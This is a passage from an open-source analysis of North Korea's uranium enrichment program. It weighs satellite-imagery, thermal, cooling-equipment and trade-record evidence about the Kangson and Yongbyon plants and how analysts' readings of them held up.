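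He could not find any cooling units either. A hall of P-2 centrifuges has to stay at roughly 20 degrees through the hot Korean summer, and the units at Yongbyon are easy to see. Kangson had possible cooling towers about 100 metres from the main building, but no visible pipes connected them to it. The power lines also looked too small for a large plant, although the main supply might have been underground.

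Satellite images from 2009 to 2017 regularly showed lorries and shipping containers around the main building. The Diplomat had treated this traffic as evidence of enrichment, since a plant needs uranium deliveries and must remove its waste. Albright thought it pointed the other way, because a working plant receives few deliveries and the one at Yongbyon had no comparable traffic, even allowing for its smaller size. He considered whether the traffic came from rebuilding the plant after a failure, but North Korea had assembled the Yongbyon plant in about 18 months at the start of the same period with very little activity visible from above.

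Albright also suggested that North Korea might have constructed the building for another purpose and converted it later, as it did with the fuel workshop at Yongbyon. Its height would then need no explanation, because the centrifuges could stand on one floor of a building designed for something else.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, made the fullest case that Kangson was not an enrichment plant, in 38 North in December 2020. He believed that North Korea probably had a second enrichment plant, but he thought Kangson was a workshop that made and tested centrifuge parts for the enrichment programme.

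Much of Heinonen's argument was about the building's structure. He inferred from the windows in a January 2003 image that it had an upper storey with a concrete floor strong enough for heavy machinery. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that damp vibration and weigh several hundred kilograms each, and he considered these too heavy for an upper floor. Centrifuges on the ground floor would be at risk if an earthquake brought the concrete down on them. He allowed that the building might instead have a single tall hall in the middle, with offices and small workshops around it. But P-2 centrifuges need only about six metres of height, and the hall looked taller than that. It reminded him of the machining halls common in North Korean industry, and he included a photograph of a tractor factory as an example.

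Besides air conditioning, the site seemed to lack several facilities he would have expected to see: maintenance workshops, somewhere to prepare new centrifuges with UF6 gas, somewhere to decontaminate broken ones, and an installation for transferring UF6 between cylinders. A three-storey building from 2015–16 could have housed some of this work, but an enrichment plant would have needed those facilities more than ten years earlier.

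Heinonen's last major point was that the governments monitoring Kangson had not seen any UF6 cylinders being moved, as a UN panel of experts had reported in August 2020. He estimated that a plant of that size would need 40 to 60 transfers a year. Commercial satellites might well miss them, but he presumed that governments had closer to continuous coverage. The comparison with Yongbyon weakens this argument, because analysts have never reported seeing a cylinder move there either, and Hecker saw centrifuges in that plant himself.

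A workshop was plausible, because if five percent of the centrifuges at Yongbyon failed each year, someone would have to make 200 replacements a year. Heinonen did not mention the truck traffic, which would have suited a workshop better than an enrichment plant. But Albright had looked at the same building two years earlier and seen no sign of facilities for making centrifuge parts.

### The annex of 2024

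In February 2024 workers began to extend the main building along its rear side, and both camps had to say what they expected the extension to hold. NK News' *North Korea expanding suspected uranium enrichment site, satellite imagery shows* described a new wall 120 metres long, about 12 metres behind the old one, and suggested the added space could hold more centrifuges. Kim had called for more nuclear weapons the year before.

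38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024) took the opposite view, based on an image taken on 1 March, before the annex had a roof. Workers were putting up walls for ten rooms, each about 11 metres long and 9 metres deep. An image from three days later showed doorways between them. 38 North concluded that the rooms were too small for a centrifuge hall and would serve as stores, workshops or offices. It said firmly that the extension would not add enrichment capacity, even if Kangson was an enrichment plant. By 27 March blue tarpaulins covered the whole site, hiding any further work on the interior.

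This was a reasonable use of a method that had worked at Yongbyon, where images taken before the roof went on showed the halls. The analysts also had better images than anyone had of Kangson's main building, which was built when commercial satellites passed much less often. In its report that August, the IAEA said of the annex only that it expanded the available floor space. It also reported that workers had enlarged a neighbouring support building in May and built a shelter connecting it to the main building and the annex.

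### What the photographs changed

On 13 September 2024 state media published five photographs of Kim in an enrichment plant, the first pictures of North Korean centrifuges seen outside the country. The report did not name the place. Some pictures showed a large hall with support columns and long rows of machines. Another showed a room with a lower ceiling and a different floor, where some centrifuges were not yet connected. According to the official text, Kim also inspected construction work to expand the plant's capacity.

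Researchers at Middlebury quickly connected the photographs with Kangson. Sam Lair said the outline of the outer wall in the second room lined up well with the new annex, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024) reports that Lewis compared the main hall's columns and surrounding offices with satellite images of the building under construction in 2002 and found a match. The two comparisons support each other, because the photographs have to fit both a twenty-year-old hall and an extension that was only a few months old.

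Several specialists were still unconvinced. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) suggested that the large hall might be at Yongbyon and that the second room could be in the Yongbyon extension of 2021–22 or at an undisclosed site. Carlin and Hecker disagreed on the same website within days. They wrote that the layout looked almost identical to the hall they had visited in 2010, but that the centrifuges and piping were different and the plant was "almost certainly outside Yongbyon". They described the reports that it was at Kangson as still in dispute.

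Heinonen kept to his view. He told Radio Free Asia that the annex had partitions that made it unsuitable for centrifuges, and that it made no sense to put machines under offices that might collapse on them. He thought Kim had probably visited a third plant. He argued that North Korea had received its first centrifuges from Pakistan in the late 1990s and must have installed them somewhere other than Yongbyon, where IAEA inspectors were then present, or Kangson, which did not yet exist. This is a good argument that North Korea had an early site elsewhere. It does much less to explain the photographs, because to match them a third plant would also need a hall like Kangson's and a new room of the right shape.

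Even those who agreed on the location differed over the annex. Jacob Bogle, a private imagery analyst, told Radio Free Asia that Kim had been at Kangson but that the annex was for supporting equipment. Some of the arguments for Kangson were poor. Daily NK chose it partly because the North Korean elite supposedly avoids Yongbyon for fear of radiation, yet Kim visited Yongbyon's enrichment plant four months later. Daily NK also reported a defector group's claim that North Korea had secretly moved its enrichment equipment from Yongbyon to Kangson. The IAEA has continued to find signs of enrichment at Yongbyon, so any move could only have been partial.

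The IAEA agreed with the Middlebury researchers in November 2024. It found the photographs consistent with the main building at Kangson and with the annex, where it said one picture showed centrifuges being installed. By the following June, Lewis and Lair (2025) had listed 24 cascades in the main hall and 12 in the annex in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*. 38 North, which had published the strongest arguments against identifying the site as an enrichment plant, was by then calling Kangson a "suspected uranium enrichment facility".

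The ten small rooms still need an explanation. The builders may have removed the walls once the tarpaulins were up, or the apparent walls may not have been full partitions. Daily NK measured nine of them in satellite images at about five metres each, too short to divide a space at least nine metres deep. Radio Free Asia reported that beams and columns visible during the annex's construction matched those in the photographs. Some of the apparent walls could therefore have been part of the structure that holds up the roof.

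### How the IAEA's wording changed

In August 2018, a month after the site became public, the IAEA wrote that the site's size and infrastructure were "not inconsistent with a centrifuge enrichment facility". The agency did not name the site and said only that it was in the vicinity of Pyongyang. Albright explained that the IAEA uses this double negative to mean it has found nothing that rules the idea out, and he called it a weak endorsement.

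A passage probably from the IAEA's 2020 report, carried by the American radio station WDEZ, said that "If the Kangson complex is a centrifuge enrichment facility", this would fit the agency's chronology of the programme. In 2021 the IAEA dropped the "if" and said that North Korea had built Kangson before the Yongbyon plant, in a sequence that fitted the chronology, and that the two shared "infrastructure characteristics". It still did not call Kangson an enrichment plant. In August 2024 it repeated the point about infrastructure and reported "ongoing activities" without saying what they were.

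In November 2024 the IAEA called the site an "undeclared enrichment facility at Kangson". Five photographs from state media led the agency to this conclusion, which it had not reached from six years of satellite images. From then on its director general, Rafael Grossi, used Kangson as a known example, comparing the second Yongbyon plant with it in June 2025 and March 2026. Davenport reports that in June 2026 he spoke of the "ongoing operation of enrichment facilities at Kangson and Yongbyon".

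The agency's August 2026 report described indications that enrichment in the annex had begun in January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. That is 21 months after the annex looked finished from outside and 16 months after Kim was photographed there, so centrifuges may be in place long before they produce anything. No inspector has been inside the building, and the agency's confidence still depends on matching photographs with satellite images.

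### Which signs held up

If the IAEA is right about Kangson, the signs that analysts used between 2018 and 2024 fared as follows.

| Sign | How analysts read it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size and construction date | For enrichment | Held up, but would also fit a workshop |
| Absence from footage of leaders' visits | For enrichment | Held up |
| US official's confirmation | For enrichment | Held up on the purpose, doubtful on the output |
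| Wall, housing and monuments | For an important secret site | Held up, but said nothing about uranium |
| Roof free of snow | For industrial activity | Held up, but said nothing about uranium |
| Ordinary gate and nearby highway | Against enrichment | Misled |
| Two rows of windows | Against enrichment, or for 12,000 centrifuges | Misled |
| No cooling units found | Against enrichment | Misled |
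| No UF6 cylinders seen | Against enrichment | Misled |
| Small rooms in the annex | Against more centrifuges | Misled |
| Frequent trucks | Both ways | Unexplained |

The signs that Kangson was an enrichment plant were mostly true but vague. They pointed to a large, secret, heated building of the right age, which could equally have been a workshop for centrifuge parts. The lack of footage was a cleverer clue, because North Korea's own publicity showed the other factories around Chollima but not this one. But this too showed only that the government wanted to hide the building.

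Only the official source pointed directly to enrichment, and outsiders could not check the claim. American officials seem to have been less accurate about the plant's size. One told The Diplomat that Kangson produced twice as much as Yongbyon, but by Lewis and Lair's later count, Kangson then had 3,936 centrifuges and Yongbyon's two halls had 4,592 in total.

Several of the signs against enrichment were things that analysts had looked for and not found. Such an absence is useful evidence only if the thing would have been visible had it been there, which was doubtful from the start for cylinders. Cooling equipment was a fairer test, since the units at Yongbyon are in plain view, but that test failed too. Beyond Parallel reports that in March 2026 Grossi likened the new Yongbyon plant's cooling capacity to Kangson's, which implies that the IAEA has identified substantial cooling equipment at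 Kangson. This may include the towers that Albright noticed, with their pipes underground. Analysts were also looking for what a P-2 plant would need. Albright had written that the P-2 does not use water cooling with individual coils, but 38 North observed that the centrifuges in the 2024 photographs appear to have them.

People on both sides misread the windows. Some inferred a second floor and doubled their estimates of the number of centrifuges, while Heinonen also inferred one but ruled centrifuges out. The match that Lewis found suggests a tall central hall with offices and support rooms around it. The windows belong to the outer rooms, so they reveal little about the hall. Lewis and Lair fit all 24 cascades into about 2,600 square metres, less than half of the building's footprint, without an upper floor.

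Heinonen's broader claim was that centrifuges are too heavy and delicate for an upper storey, but the IAEA now believes that the second plant at Yongbyon has cascades on both floors. North Korean engineers had been running centrifuges for well over a decade by the time of that plant, so it does not prove that they could have done the same in 2003. Still, analysts can no longer dismiss a building because it has two storeys, and the floor area visible from above may be only half the total.

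The small rooms in the annex were the most convincing of the misleading signs because analysts could see them directly. Lair and his co-authors treat the lack of inner walls in the L-shaped addition at Yongbyon as evidence against offices. If a centrifuge hall can look like a row of offices during construction, as the annex suggests, an open floor is a weaker reason to expect centrifuges.

The truck traffic is still unexplained, so it is unclear how long Kangson has been enriching uranium. The photographs show what was in the building in 2024, but not what was there in 2009 or 2017, when the traffic looked wrong for an enrichment plant. If North Korea converted the building later, as Albright thought possible, Heinonen could even have been right about the workshop in 2020. The building's design makes this less likely. Its inner hall matches the centrifuge halls at Yongbyon and Kahuta in length,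 so the builders probably had centrifuges in mind from the start. Lewis and Lair therefore date the plant to 2003. They put the main hall's capacity at about 70 kilograms of HEU a year, so estimates of Kangson's total output depend heavily on the starting date.

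## Heat, snow and cooling equipment as signs of operation

A hall can hold centrifuges for many months without enriching anything, as seems to have happened at the Kangson annex. Estimates of how much uranium North Korea has enriched therefore depend on when its plants were running. Outsiders judge this mainly from heat, by looking for melted snow on roofs, cooling equipment, and warm patches in thermal satellite images.

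### How much heat there is to find

A plant with a capacity of 16,000 SWU a year would need 4,000 centrifuges if each produced 4 SWU a year. 38 North used that capacity for Yongbyon's first two halls together, and Lair gives almost the same figure, 15,744, for the main hall at Kangson. If each centrifuge draws 200 watts, Habib's figure for a P-2, the plant uses a steady 0.8 megawatts, or about 440 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. The Physics Today average of 160 watts per square metre gives a similar result, about 0.9 megawatts, if it applies to the whole of Kangson's main building. Nobody outside North Korea has measured the real machines, but a plant of this size probably gives off around one megawatt of heat.

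Even the older and smaller of Yongbyon's two reactors gives off far more heat than the centrifuge plant. The "5-megawatt" in its name refers to electricity. If it were as efficient as the light-water reactor, it would give off about 12 megawatts of waste heat at full power, roughly fifteen times as much as the plant, and a design of its age probably wastes more. Most of this heat leaves as warm water at a single outlet on the river. In an image from 5 December 2025, with snow on the ground, the Institute for Science and International Security identified hot water flowing from the reactor and steam rising from its turbine building.

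A centrifuge plant has no such outlet. Its heat spreads through a hall and leaves through the roof, walls and cooling system. In Kangson's main hall, which measures 93 by 24 metres, 0.8 megawatts comes to about 350 watts per square metre of floor. Strong midday sun delivers about three times as much to the roof.

### Snow on the roof

Weak heat can still melt snow, given enough time. Ten centimetres of fresh snow contain roughly ten kilograms of water per square metre, and melting that much takes about 3.3 megajoules. If just a tenth of the heat in the Kangson hall escaped through the roof, it could clear the snow in little more than a day, ignoring the heat the snow loses to cold air. An ordinary optical satellite can then photograph the bare roof in far more detail than a thermal satellite can record its temperature.

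Analysts compare a building's roof with others in the same image, because they have all had the same weather. A bare roof among white ones suggests that the building is warm inside. In 38 North's image of Yongbyon from 31 January 2025, the roofs of the older reactor and its turbine building were free of snow, and snow was also melting on the neighbouring spent fuel store. The bare roof that Lewis noticed at Kangson was the same kind of sign.

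However, any heated building with a thin roof can melt the snow on it. This could be a machine shop kept warm for its workers, or a centrifuge hall that engineers are heating while they fit it out, as they may have been at Kangson in early 2003. Sunshine also clears dark or south-facing roofs first, and people sometimes sweep snow off roofs.

The position of a bare patch in the snow can help show whether a plant is enriching. At the original Yongbyon plant, 38 North noticed snow melting above the stations where operators feed UF6 into the cascades and collect it afterwards. Operators need to warm the UF6 cylinders only when the plant is enriching. A warm patch there is better evidence than a warm centrifuge hall, because operators may heat or cool the hall whether or not the centrifuges contain gas. But analysts have to know where the feed stations are. They could rely on what Hecker's group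 had learned at Yongbyon in 2010, but had no such information for Kangson.

Snow that stays on the roof is weak evidence that a plant is idle, since good insulation can keep it there while the plant runs. In a plant with two floors of centrifuges, like the second one at Yongbyon, the upper floor also separates the lower machines from the roof. The method works only between a snowfall and the next general thaw, so it cannot show whether a plant ran in summer.

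### Cooling units outside the building

In summer the operators have to maintain the steady 20 degrees or so that Albright gave for a P-2 hall. Large cooling units outside a building therefore suggest that its contents are sensitive to temperature, and changes to the units can suggest when the plant started or stopped.

The original Yongbyon plant has the longest record. It had three cooling units at first and six after the second hall doubled its floor space in 2013. According to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center’s UEP May Not Be Operating* (2021), the three new units stood too close to the building and caused condensation that left frost and stains on the roof. North Korea replaced them in 2014, but only after another set was ready beside the first hall's units. 38 North inferred that the engineers had arranged the work so that the centrifuges could keep running. One unit disappeared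 permanently in 2020.

These cooling units gave off vapour in cold weather, and the stains on nearby roofs grew over the years, both signs that the air conditioning was working. But 38 North warned that operators would very likely keep it on even when they were not enriching, to hold the temperature steady and the air clean. Working coolers are therefore weak evidence of enrichment, though missing ones looked like much better evidence of a shutdown, because centrifuges cannot run for long without cooling.

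Between 25 August and 1 September 2021, the remaining cooling units disappeared. 38 North counted five, while Lewis and colleagues wrote of six, apparently including the one that had gone the year before. 38 North concluded that the plant was unlikely to be running unless it had another way to cool itself. It suggested that North Korea might be improving the system or that the units had worn out. Such equipment usually lasts 15 to 20 years and these units were at most about eleven years old, but poor maintenance and an unsteady power supply could have worn them out early.

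If the removal was part of the overhaul that Lewis and colleagues suspected, new units should have appeared once the work was finished. By December 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security still could not tell how the plant was keeping its temperature constant. Yet a UN panel of experts on North Korea judged that the plant ran continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024, and the IAEA believes it was still operating in 2026. If they are right, an analyst who relied on the cooling units would have wrongly judged the plant idle for more than four years.

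North Korea may have moved the cooling equipment indoors or changed the cooling method. If the Yongbyon machines have cooling coils like those 38 North noticed in the Kangson photographs, water could carry their heat through buried pipes to equipment some distance away. Kangson's cooling units are also hard to find in commercial images, although the Institute reports that units resembling Yongbyon's were a key consideration in governments' assessment of the site. Governments have sharper images and perhaps other sources, so their analysts may be able to use cooling units as evidence, even though the units are of little help to everyone else.

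### What a thermal satellite measures

All surfaces give off infrared radiation, and they give off more as they get warmer. A thermal satellite records this radiation, and analysts convert it into a surface temperature. They correct for the atmosphere and for the surface material, since bare metal radiates less than paint at the same temperature. The satellite measures only a building's outer surface, so it cannot record the air temperature inside or what the machines are doing.

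Most published thermal studies of North Korea use the American Landsat satellites, whose images are free. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* gives a resolution of about 100 metres for Landsat 8 and 9, which between them pass over about every eight days. One thermal pixel covers about 10,000 square metres, and the satellite records a single value for all the roofs, roads, trees and bare ground inside it. Kangson's main hall covers 2,232 square metres, or 22 percent of a pixel. If its roof were five degrees warmer than everything around it, the pixel would read only about one degree warmer. If the hall were split evenly among four pixels, each would read about 0.3 degrees warmer.

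Clouds make many of the images unusable. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reviewed 19 Landsat 7 images from a ten-month period and rejected seven as too cloudy. All 19 were taken during the day, when sunlight can heat the roofs.

Beyond Parallel tested the method on Yongbyon using one daytime image for each month from January 2022 to March 2024. It rescaled the temperatures so that images from different seasons could be compared, then checked the warm patches against what others had reported about each building. At the enrichment plant, it found a strong pattern in twelve months and a weak or almost indistinguishable one in fourteen, and it put June 2023 in neither group. In the 25 months when the UN panel believed the plant was running, the pattern was strong in eleven and weak in thirteen, so the method missed the plant's operation slightly more often than it detected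 it.

All eight images from December, January and February showed a weak pattern or none. If the warmth came mostly from the centrifuges, it should be easiest to see in winter, when the contrast between a heated hall and frozen ground is greatest. The laboratory that separates plutonium, half a valley away and with a different working schedule, also had weak readings in all eight winter months. Both sites have dark roofs, which Beyond Parallel itself named as a source of false warmth. The most likely explanation is that much of the "strong" signal in the other months came from sunshine that the rescaling had not removed. Coolers running harder in summer might explain some of it at the enrichment plant, but very little at the laboratory.

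Beyond Parallel reported no false positives (strong heat from a building that was not operating), but only for the two reactors. The enrichment plant could not provide a proper test, because the UN panel thought it was running for almost the whole period. A better test came a year earlier, when Beyond Parallel concluded from Landsat images of March and April 2021 that enrichment was continuing at Yongbyon and might have increased slightly in April. But on 1 March, Grossi had told the IAEA board that there were no signs of the plant producing enriched uranium, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA*, and 38 North noted that the agency was still reporting no enrichment in June.

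The Landsat detection in spring 2021 was probably a false positive. The IAEA did not publish its evidence and could have been wrong, but it had more kinds of information than a few thermal images, and the removal of the cooling units that summer makes more sense if the machines had already stopped. With misses in half the months and at least one likely false alarm, Landsat can slightly strengthen a case based on other evidence, but it cannot establish whether this plant is running.

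### Finer images

SatVu, a British company, has flown a much sharper thermal camera. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and recorded heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to SpaceNews' *SatVu to expand thermal imaging constellation with NATO-backed funds*. At that resolution, Kangson's main hall would fill about 180 pixels instead of a fifth of one. An analyst could distinguish the hall's roof from the offices on either side and perhaps pick out individual cooling units.

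HotSat-1 photographed Yongbyon before it failed after six months in orbit. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes a series of images from late 2023. The 28 October image showed little heat, and haze spoiled the one from 17 November. On 23 November and 6 December, the images showed that both reactors were warm and heated water was flowing from a pumping station. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) also reports heat at the switchyard that connects the light-water reactor to the power supply, and takes this and the steady flow of warm water to mean that the reactor was being tested or had just started. SatVu's account does not mention the enrichment halls.

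SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's database entry, *Satellite*, lists it as operational, in an orbit that crosses the equator at local noon. Half an orbit later it is on the night side, so it should also pass over Korea around midnight, when a roof heated from inside is much easier to identify than it is in sunlight. The sites in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) are a refinery in Cuba, another in India and a gas plant in Australia, all of which release far more heat than a centrifuge plant. A series of winter night images of Kangson, compared with images of a similar heated factory nearby, would fairly test what the sharper camera can add.

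### When the heat is hidden, and when it is plain

Even a better thermal camera can't detect heat that doesn't reach a building's surface. North Korea replaced and repainted the walls and roof of its older reactor between April and August 2025. In Landsat data from 21 December, Bruce Songhak Chung, a former South Korean intelligence analyst, found that the building was at minus 5 to minus 6 degrees, colder than the nearby river. On 22 January 2026, it was about as cold as the forest on the opposite bank. The reactor was running, because warm water was still melting ice along the river. Chung argued in Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* that North Korea had probably insulated the building, though he could not tell whether it wanted to save heat or hide it from satellites.

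His readings are less strange than he suggests. The air temperature in December ranged from minus 2 to minus 7, so the walls were about as cold as the air, which is normal for a well-insulated building. The river was unusually warm because the reactors were heating it. Landsat's large pixels would also have mixed the building with its frozen surroundings, and Beyond Parallel had found weak readings over working reactors before the renovation. Still, the bare roofs of January 2025 show that the building used to leak heat, and insulation is cheap and ordinary. Insulation cannot hide a reactor, because the reactor's heat has to go into the river, but it could block the only heat from a centrifuge plant that outsiders have a realistic chance of detecting.

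The uranium mill at Pyongsan, which turns ore into concentrate, is easier to monitor because its heat comes from an industrial process spread over several buildings. Daily NK compared Landsat images from June 2024 and June 2025 and found the mill far hotter in the second year. Two summer images are weak evidence, since a dry, sunny day can also warm roofs. But another satellite, which records light at night, showed the site lit more often at one in the morning than in earlier years. Sunny weather cannot explain the extra lighting, so the two observations together make a reasonable case that the mill was busier, though they do not show how much more concentrate it made.

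### The newest halls, 2025 and 2026

At the second Yongbyon plant, analysts could follow the cooling equipment from the day it arrived. The Independent's *New satellite images show North Korea building secret uranium enrichment plant* reports that 38 North identified six possible heat exchangers on the building's south-east side in an image from 22 October 2025. The original plant also had six units when it had two halls. By Lair's count, those two halls together hold 4,592 centrifuges, the same number as the new building. The match is suggestive, but nobody knows whether the units have the same capacity, and the number of centrifuges in the new building is disputed.

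In early 2026 the IAEA saw signs that one component of the cooling system was working, according to *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea*, a summary of Korean press reports on the agency's August findings. Workers were probably still fitting out the interior in March, so the working component did not mean that enrichment had begun. Engineers would want to test the cooling before relying on it, and to keep the air clean while installing the machines. The early start fits 38 North's warning that air conditioning can run without enrichment.

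Kangson's annex followed a similar order. The IAEA reported a delivery of additional cooling units to the site in August 2025, and the signs of operation in the annex began five months later. Reuters' account of the findings, in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA exposes secret new Pyonyang's uranium plant built to boost warheads*, mentions "indications" but does not describe them. If the agency saw only cooling equipment running, January 2026 could be when engineers began testing the annex, and enrichment could have started later. If it saw something closer to the process itself, such as heat from a feed station, January would be a firmer start date for enrichment. At Lair's figure of 37 kilograms of HEU a year for the hall, each month of uncertainty about the start date changes the estimate of total production by about three kilograms.

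## Trade records and uranium supply

Heat and cooling equipment can help show when a plant is running, but not how many centrifuges it contains. Trade records can help analysts estimate that number, because North Korea has had to buy many parts and materials abroad and foreign governments have tracked some of the purchases. They can also give warning before there is a building to watch. Uranium ore provides a separate check, since North Korea cannot enrich more uranium than it mines and mills.

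### From a purchase to a number of machines

North Korea began with a small kit from Pakistan. In *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity*, Heinonen (2020) describes a delivery after 1997 of about two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, other equipment and a little UF6. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2009) adds blueprints, a flow meter and special oils. Two dozen centrifuges are enough to copy the design but far too few to equip a plant. By Heinonen's rule of thumb, an experienced developer spends a year testing single centrifuges, a year on small cascades, a year on full-size ones and two more building a demonstration plant of 1,000 to 2,000 machines. He concluded that North Korea could have had such a plant in 2005 at the earliest.

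Because the North Koreans were copying a known design, investigators knew which purchases to look for. Evidence from prosecutions of A. Q. Khan's associates in several countries had shown much of what Pakistan bought for its own P-2 plants. Albright writes that Western governments matched North Korean orders to the same items, and that for years the North Koreans often did not hide who was buying. He established from interviews with nuclear officials in Pyongyang in 2011 that the Yongbyon cascades also followed a Pakistani design.

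Some purchases point to enrichment more clearly than others. Vacuum equipment has many industrial uses, but Heinonen treats North Korea's purchases in the late 1980s as significant, partly because the same European firms were involved in the enrichment programmes of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan. Frequency converters, which supply the high-frequency current that centrifuge motors need, are more specialised. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* reports an attempt to buy two from a Japanese manufacturer in 1999 and another to buy three about four years later. One converter can drive many centrifuges, so these orders don't show how many centrifuges there were. Maraging steel, used for P-2 rotors, is a stronger clue because developing countries find it very hard to make.

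Casings are the easiest item to count, since each centrifuge has one. Albright's records include 8,000 aluminium casings from the Russian company Norilsk Nickel, while the Bulletin lists 150 tons of high-strength aluminium tubes from a Russian trader. If these were the same order, each casing weighed about 19 kilograms. A cylinder of the size Hecker saw, 20 centimetres across and 1.8 metres high, would then have walls about 6 millimetres thick, which is plausible for a casing that must hold a vacuum. An analyst who knew only the tonnage would have to guess the thickness, and assuming 3 millimetres instead of 6 would double the estimated number of centrifuges.

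### The argument over the aluminium tubes

The best-documented purchase is a shipment of 214 aluminium tubes that never reached North Korea. Authorities intercepted it on a French freighter at the Egyptian port of Damietta in April 2003, after a tip from German intelligence. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reports that prosecutors charged the head of the German firm Optronic and two employees of a shipping company who had declared that the tubes were for the Chinese aircraft industry. According to Der Spiegel, a North Korean diplomat who represented his country at the IAEA had been in touch with Optronic since the 1980s.

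By then the United States had concluded from North Korea's interest in such tubes that the country was building a centrifuge plant. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that there was "clear evidence" that construction had begun. The agency expected the finished plant to make enough HEU for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

In *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, Albright (2007) argued that this assessment relied too heavily on orders for thousands of tubes from Germany and Russia. He noted that the CIA had made a similar argument about Iraq in the same period and been wrong. He accepted that North Korea's tubes, unlike Iraq's, matched a centrifuge part, the outer casing of a P-2. But such tubes were easy to buy, and no one had seen large purchases of the more sensitive parts a plant would also need. North Korea might have put the tubes in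 storage, bought them for another country, or begun a plant and given up. He concluded that a large plant "likely does not exist".

Eleven years later, Albright took the same purchases as a sign that North Korea had built at least one production plant in the early to mid-2000s. If Lewis and Lair are right that Kangson was enriching uranium from 2003, the CIA was right about the construction. The Diplomat reported that US intelligence first noticed Kangson in 2007, so the agency seems to have reached its conclusion before finding the building. The purchases would then have given about five years' warning.

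Albright's objection was still reasonable in 2007 because the tubes alone could not rule out his other explanations. North Korea later handed some tubes to the United States and said they were for artillery, but American tests found traces of HEU on them, according to Fox News' *North Korean Tubes Found to Be Contaminated With Uranium Traces*. The traces made the artillery claim harder to believe but did not prove that North Korea was enriching uranium, since they could have come from used Pakistani equipment.

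### Matching the purchases to the plants

In his 2018 list, Albright grouped the purchases into several peaks and took each as a possible effort to equip a plant. The table compares these peaks with the nearest known construction. The number of centrifuges at Kangson comes from Lewis and Lair.

| Purchases | Enough for | Nearest known construction | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 8,000–12,000 centrifuges | Kangson's main hall, with 3,936 | Two to three times too many |
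| 2003–08 | Possibly several thousand more | None known | No match |
| Around 2008 | 2,000 | Original Yongbyon plant, with about 2,000 | Close |
| End of 2010 | 500–1,000 | Second Yongbyon hall, with room for about 2,000 | Half or less |
| Early 2016 | One LEU cascade | None until 2021 | No match |

The 2008 peak fits best in both number and date, but hindsight may partly explain the match. In October 2010, a month before Hecker's visit, Albright and Brannan reported finding no evidence that North Korea had bought the material for a 3,000-centrifuge plant, according to UPI (2010). They thought it had moved towards a plant, at least on a pilot scale. Governments may have had the 2008 records all along, or they may have recognised the purpose of the purchases only after learning that 2,000 centrifuges existed.

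Albright also linked the purchases of late 2010 to the second Yongbyon hall, but those parts would have filled at most half of it. North Korea could have made the rest, used leftovers from earlier orders or bought more without being noticed. The 2016 purchase was smaller still, enough for one cascade. Albright counted six cascades of 344 centrifuges at Yongbyon, 2,064 in total, so the purchase could have been for a modest addition or for spares.

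Together, the peaks are too large for the plants that analysts know of. Without the uncertain purchases of 2003 to 2008, they would supply about 10,800 to 15,300 centrifuges. Lewis and Lair count about 8,500 in the halls that existed before 2021, which leaves at least 2,300 unexplained.

Breakage could account for that smaller figure. Thousands of centrifuges broke in Pakistan's and Iran's programmes, and Albright suggested the same might have happened in North Korea. If five percent failed each year, the rate Heinonen used as an example, Kangson's main hall alone would have needed about 2,600 replacements between 2003 and 2016. The surplus might instead have gone into storage and later filled the Yongbyon extension of 2021–22 or the Kangson annex, which by Lair's count hold just under 2,000 centrifuges each. Or it might be running in a plant no one has found. The purchases are consistent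 with all three explanations.

Albright's totals also seem to include attempted purchases, such as the tubes stopped at Damietta, which would make them too high. But governments miss some shipments, and Albright thought his totals were more likely to be too low.

Albright and Walrond (2012), in *North Korea's Estimated Stocks of Plutonium and Weapon-Grade Uranium*, explain how a shipment can escape notice. North Korea hires a private Chinese company, which orders the goods from a foreign manufacturer or the manufacturer's branch in China. The company names itself, or a respectable firm in a nearby country, as the final user. The manufacturer sees an ordinary sale, and the goods then cross the border into North Korea. A European intelligence agency told Albright and Walrond that North Korea had sought enough goods for 10,000 centrifuges over ten years, which roughly matches the peaks.

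### When North Korea makes its own parts

In a late 2010 lecture published by ICAS, Albright called enrichment "a little easier to deal with" than plutonium, because North Korea had to go abroad for the technology. Three years later, two American researchers found evidence that North Korea was becoming less dependent on technology from abroad.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Joshua Pollack, a proliferation specialist, began their work together with a newspaper picture from June 2013, when state media showed Kim Jong Un at a factory. Kemp recognised one of the machines there as a flow-forming lathe and drew attention to it in *Is This Where North Korea Makes Its Centrifuges?* (Kemp, 2013). Pollack told the radio station WSHU (2013) that such a lathe stretches a thick, rough metal cylinder into a thin, strong one. P-2 centrifuge rotors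 are made this way.

In *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, Pollack identified at least three generations of these lathes in state media. Their most distinctive feature is a carriage with three rollers spaced evenly around the spinning workpiece. The lathe shown at the Kusong machine-tool plant in September 2006 had no computer control, and Pollack thought it might be a prototype built in North Korea. One shown at a "tractor plant" in Kanggye in December 2009 had a computer panel, and a third design appeared there in June 2013. The nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) reports that Albright and Heinonen agreed about what the machines were but noted that no one knew where all of them had been made.

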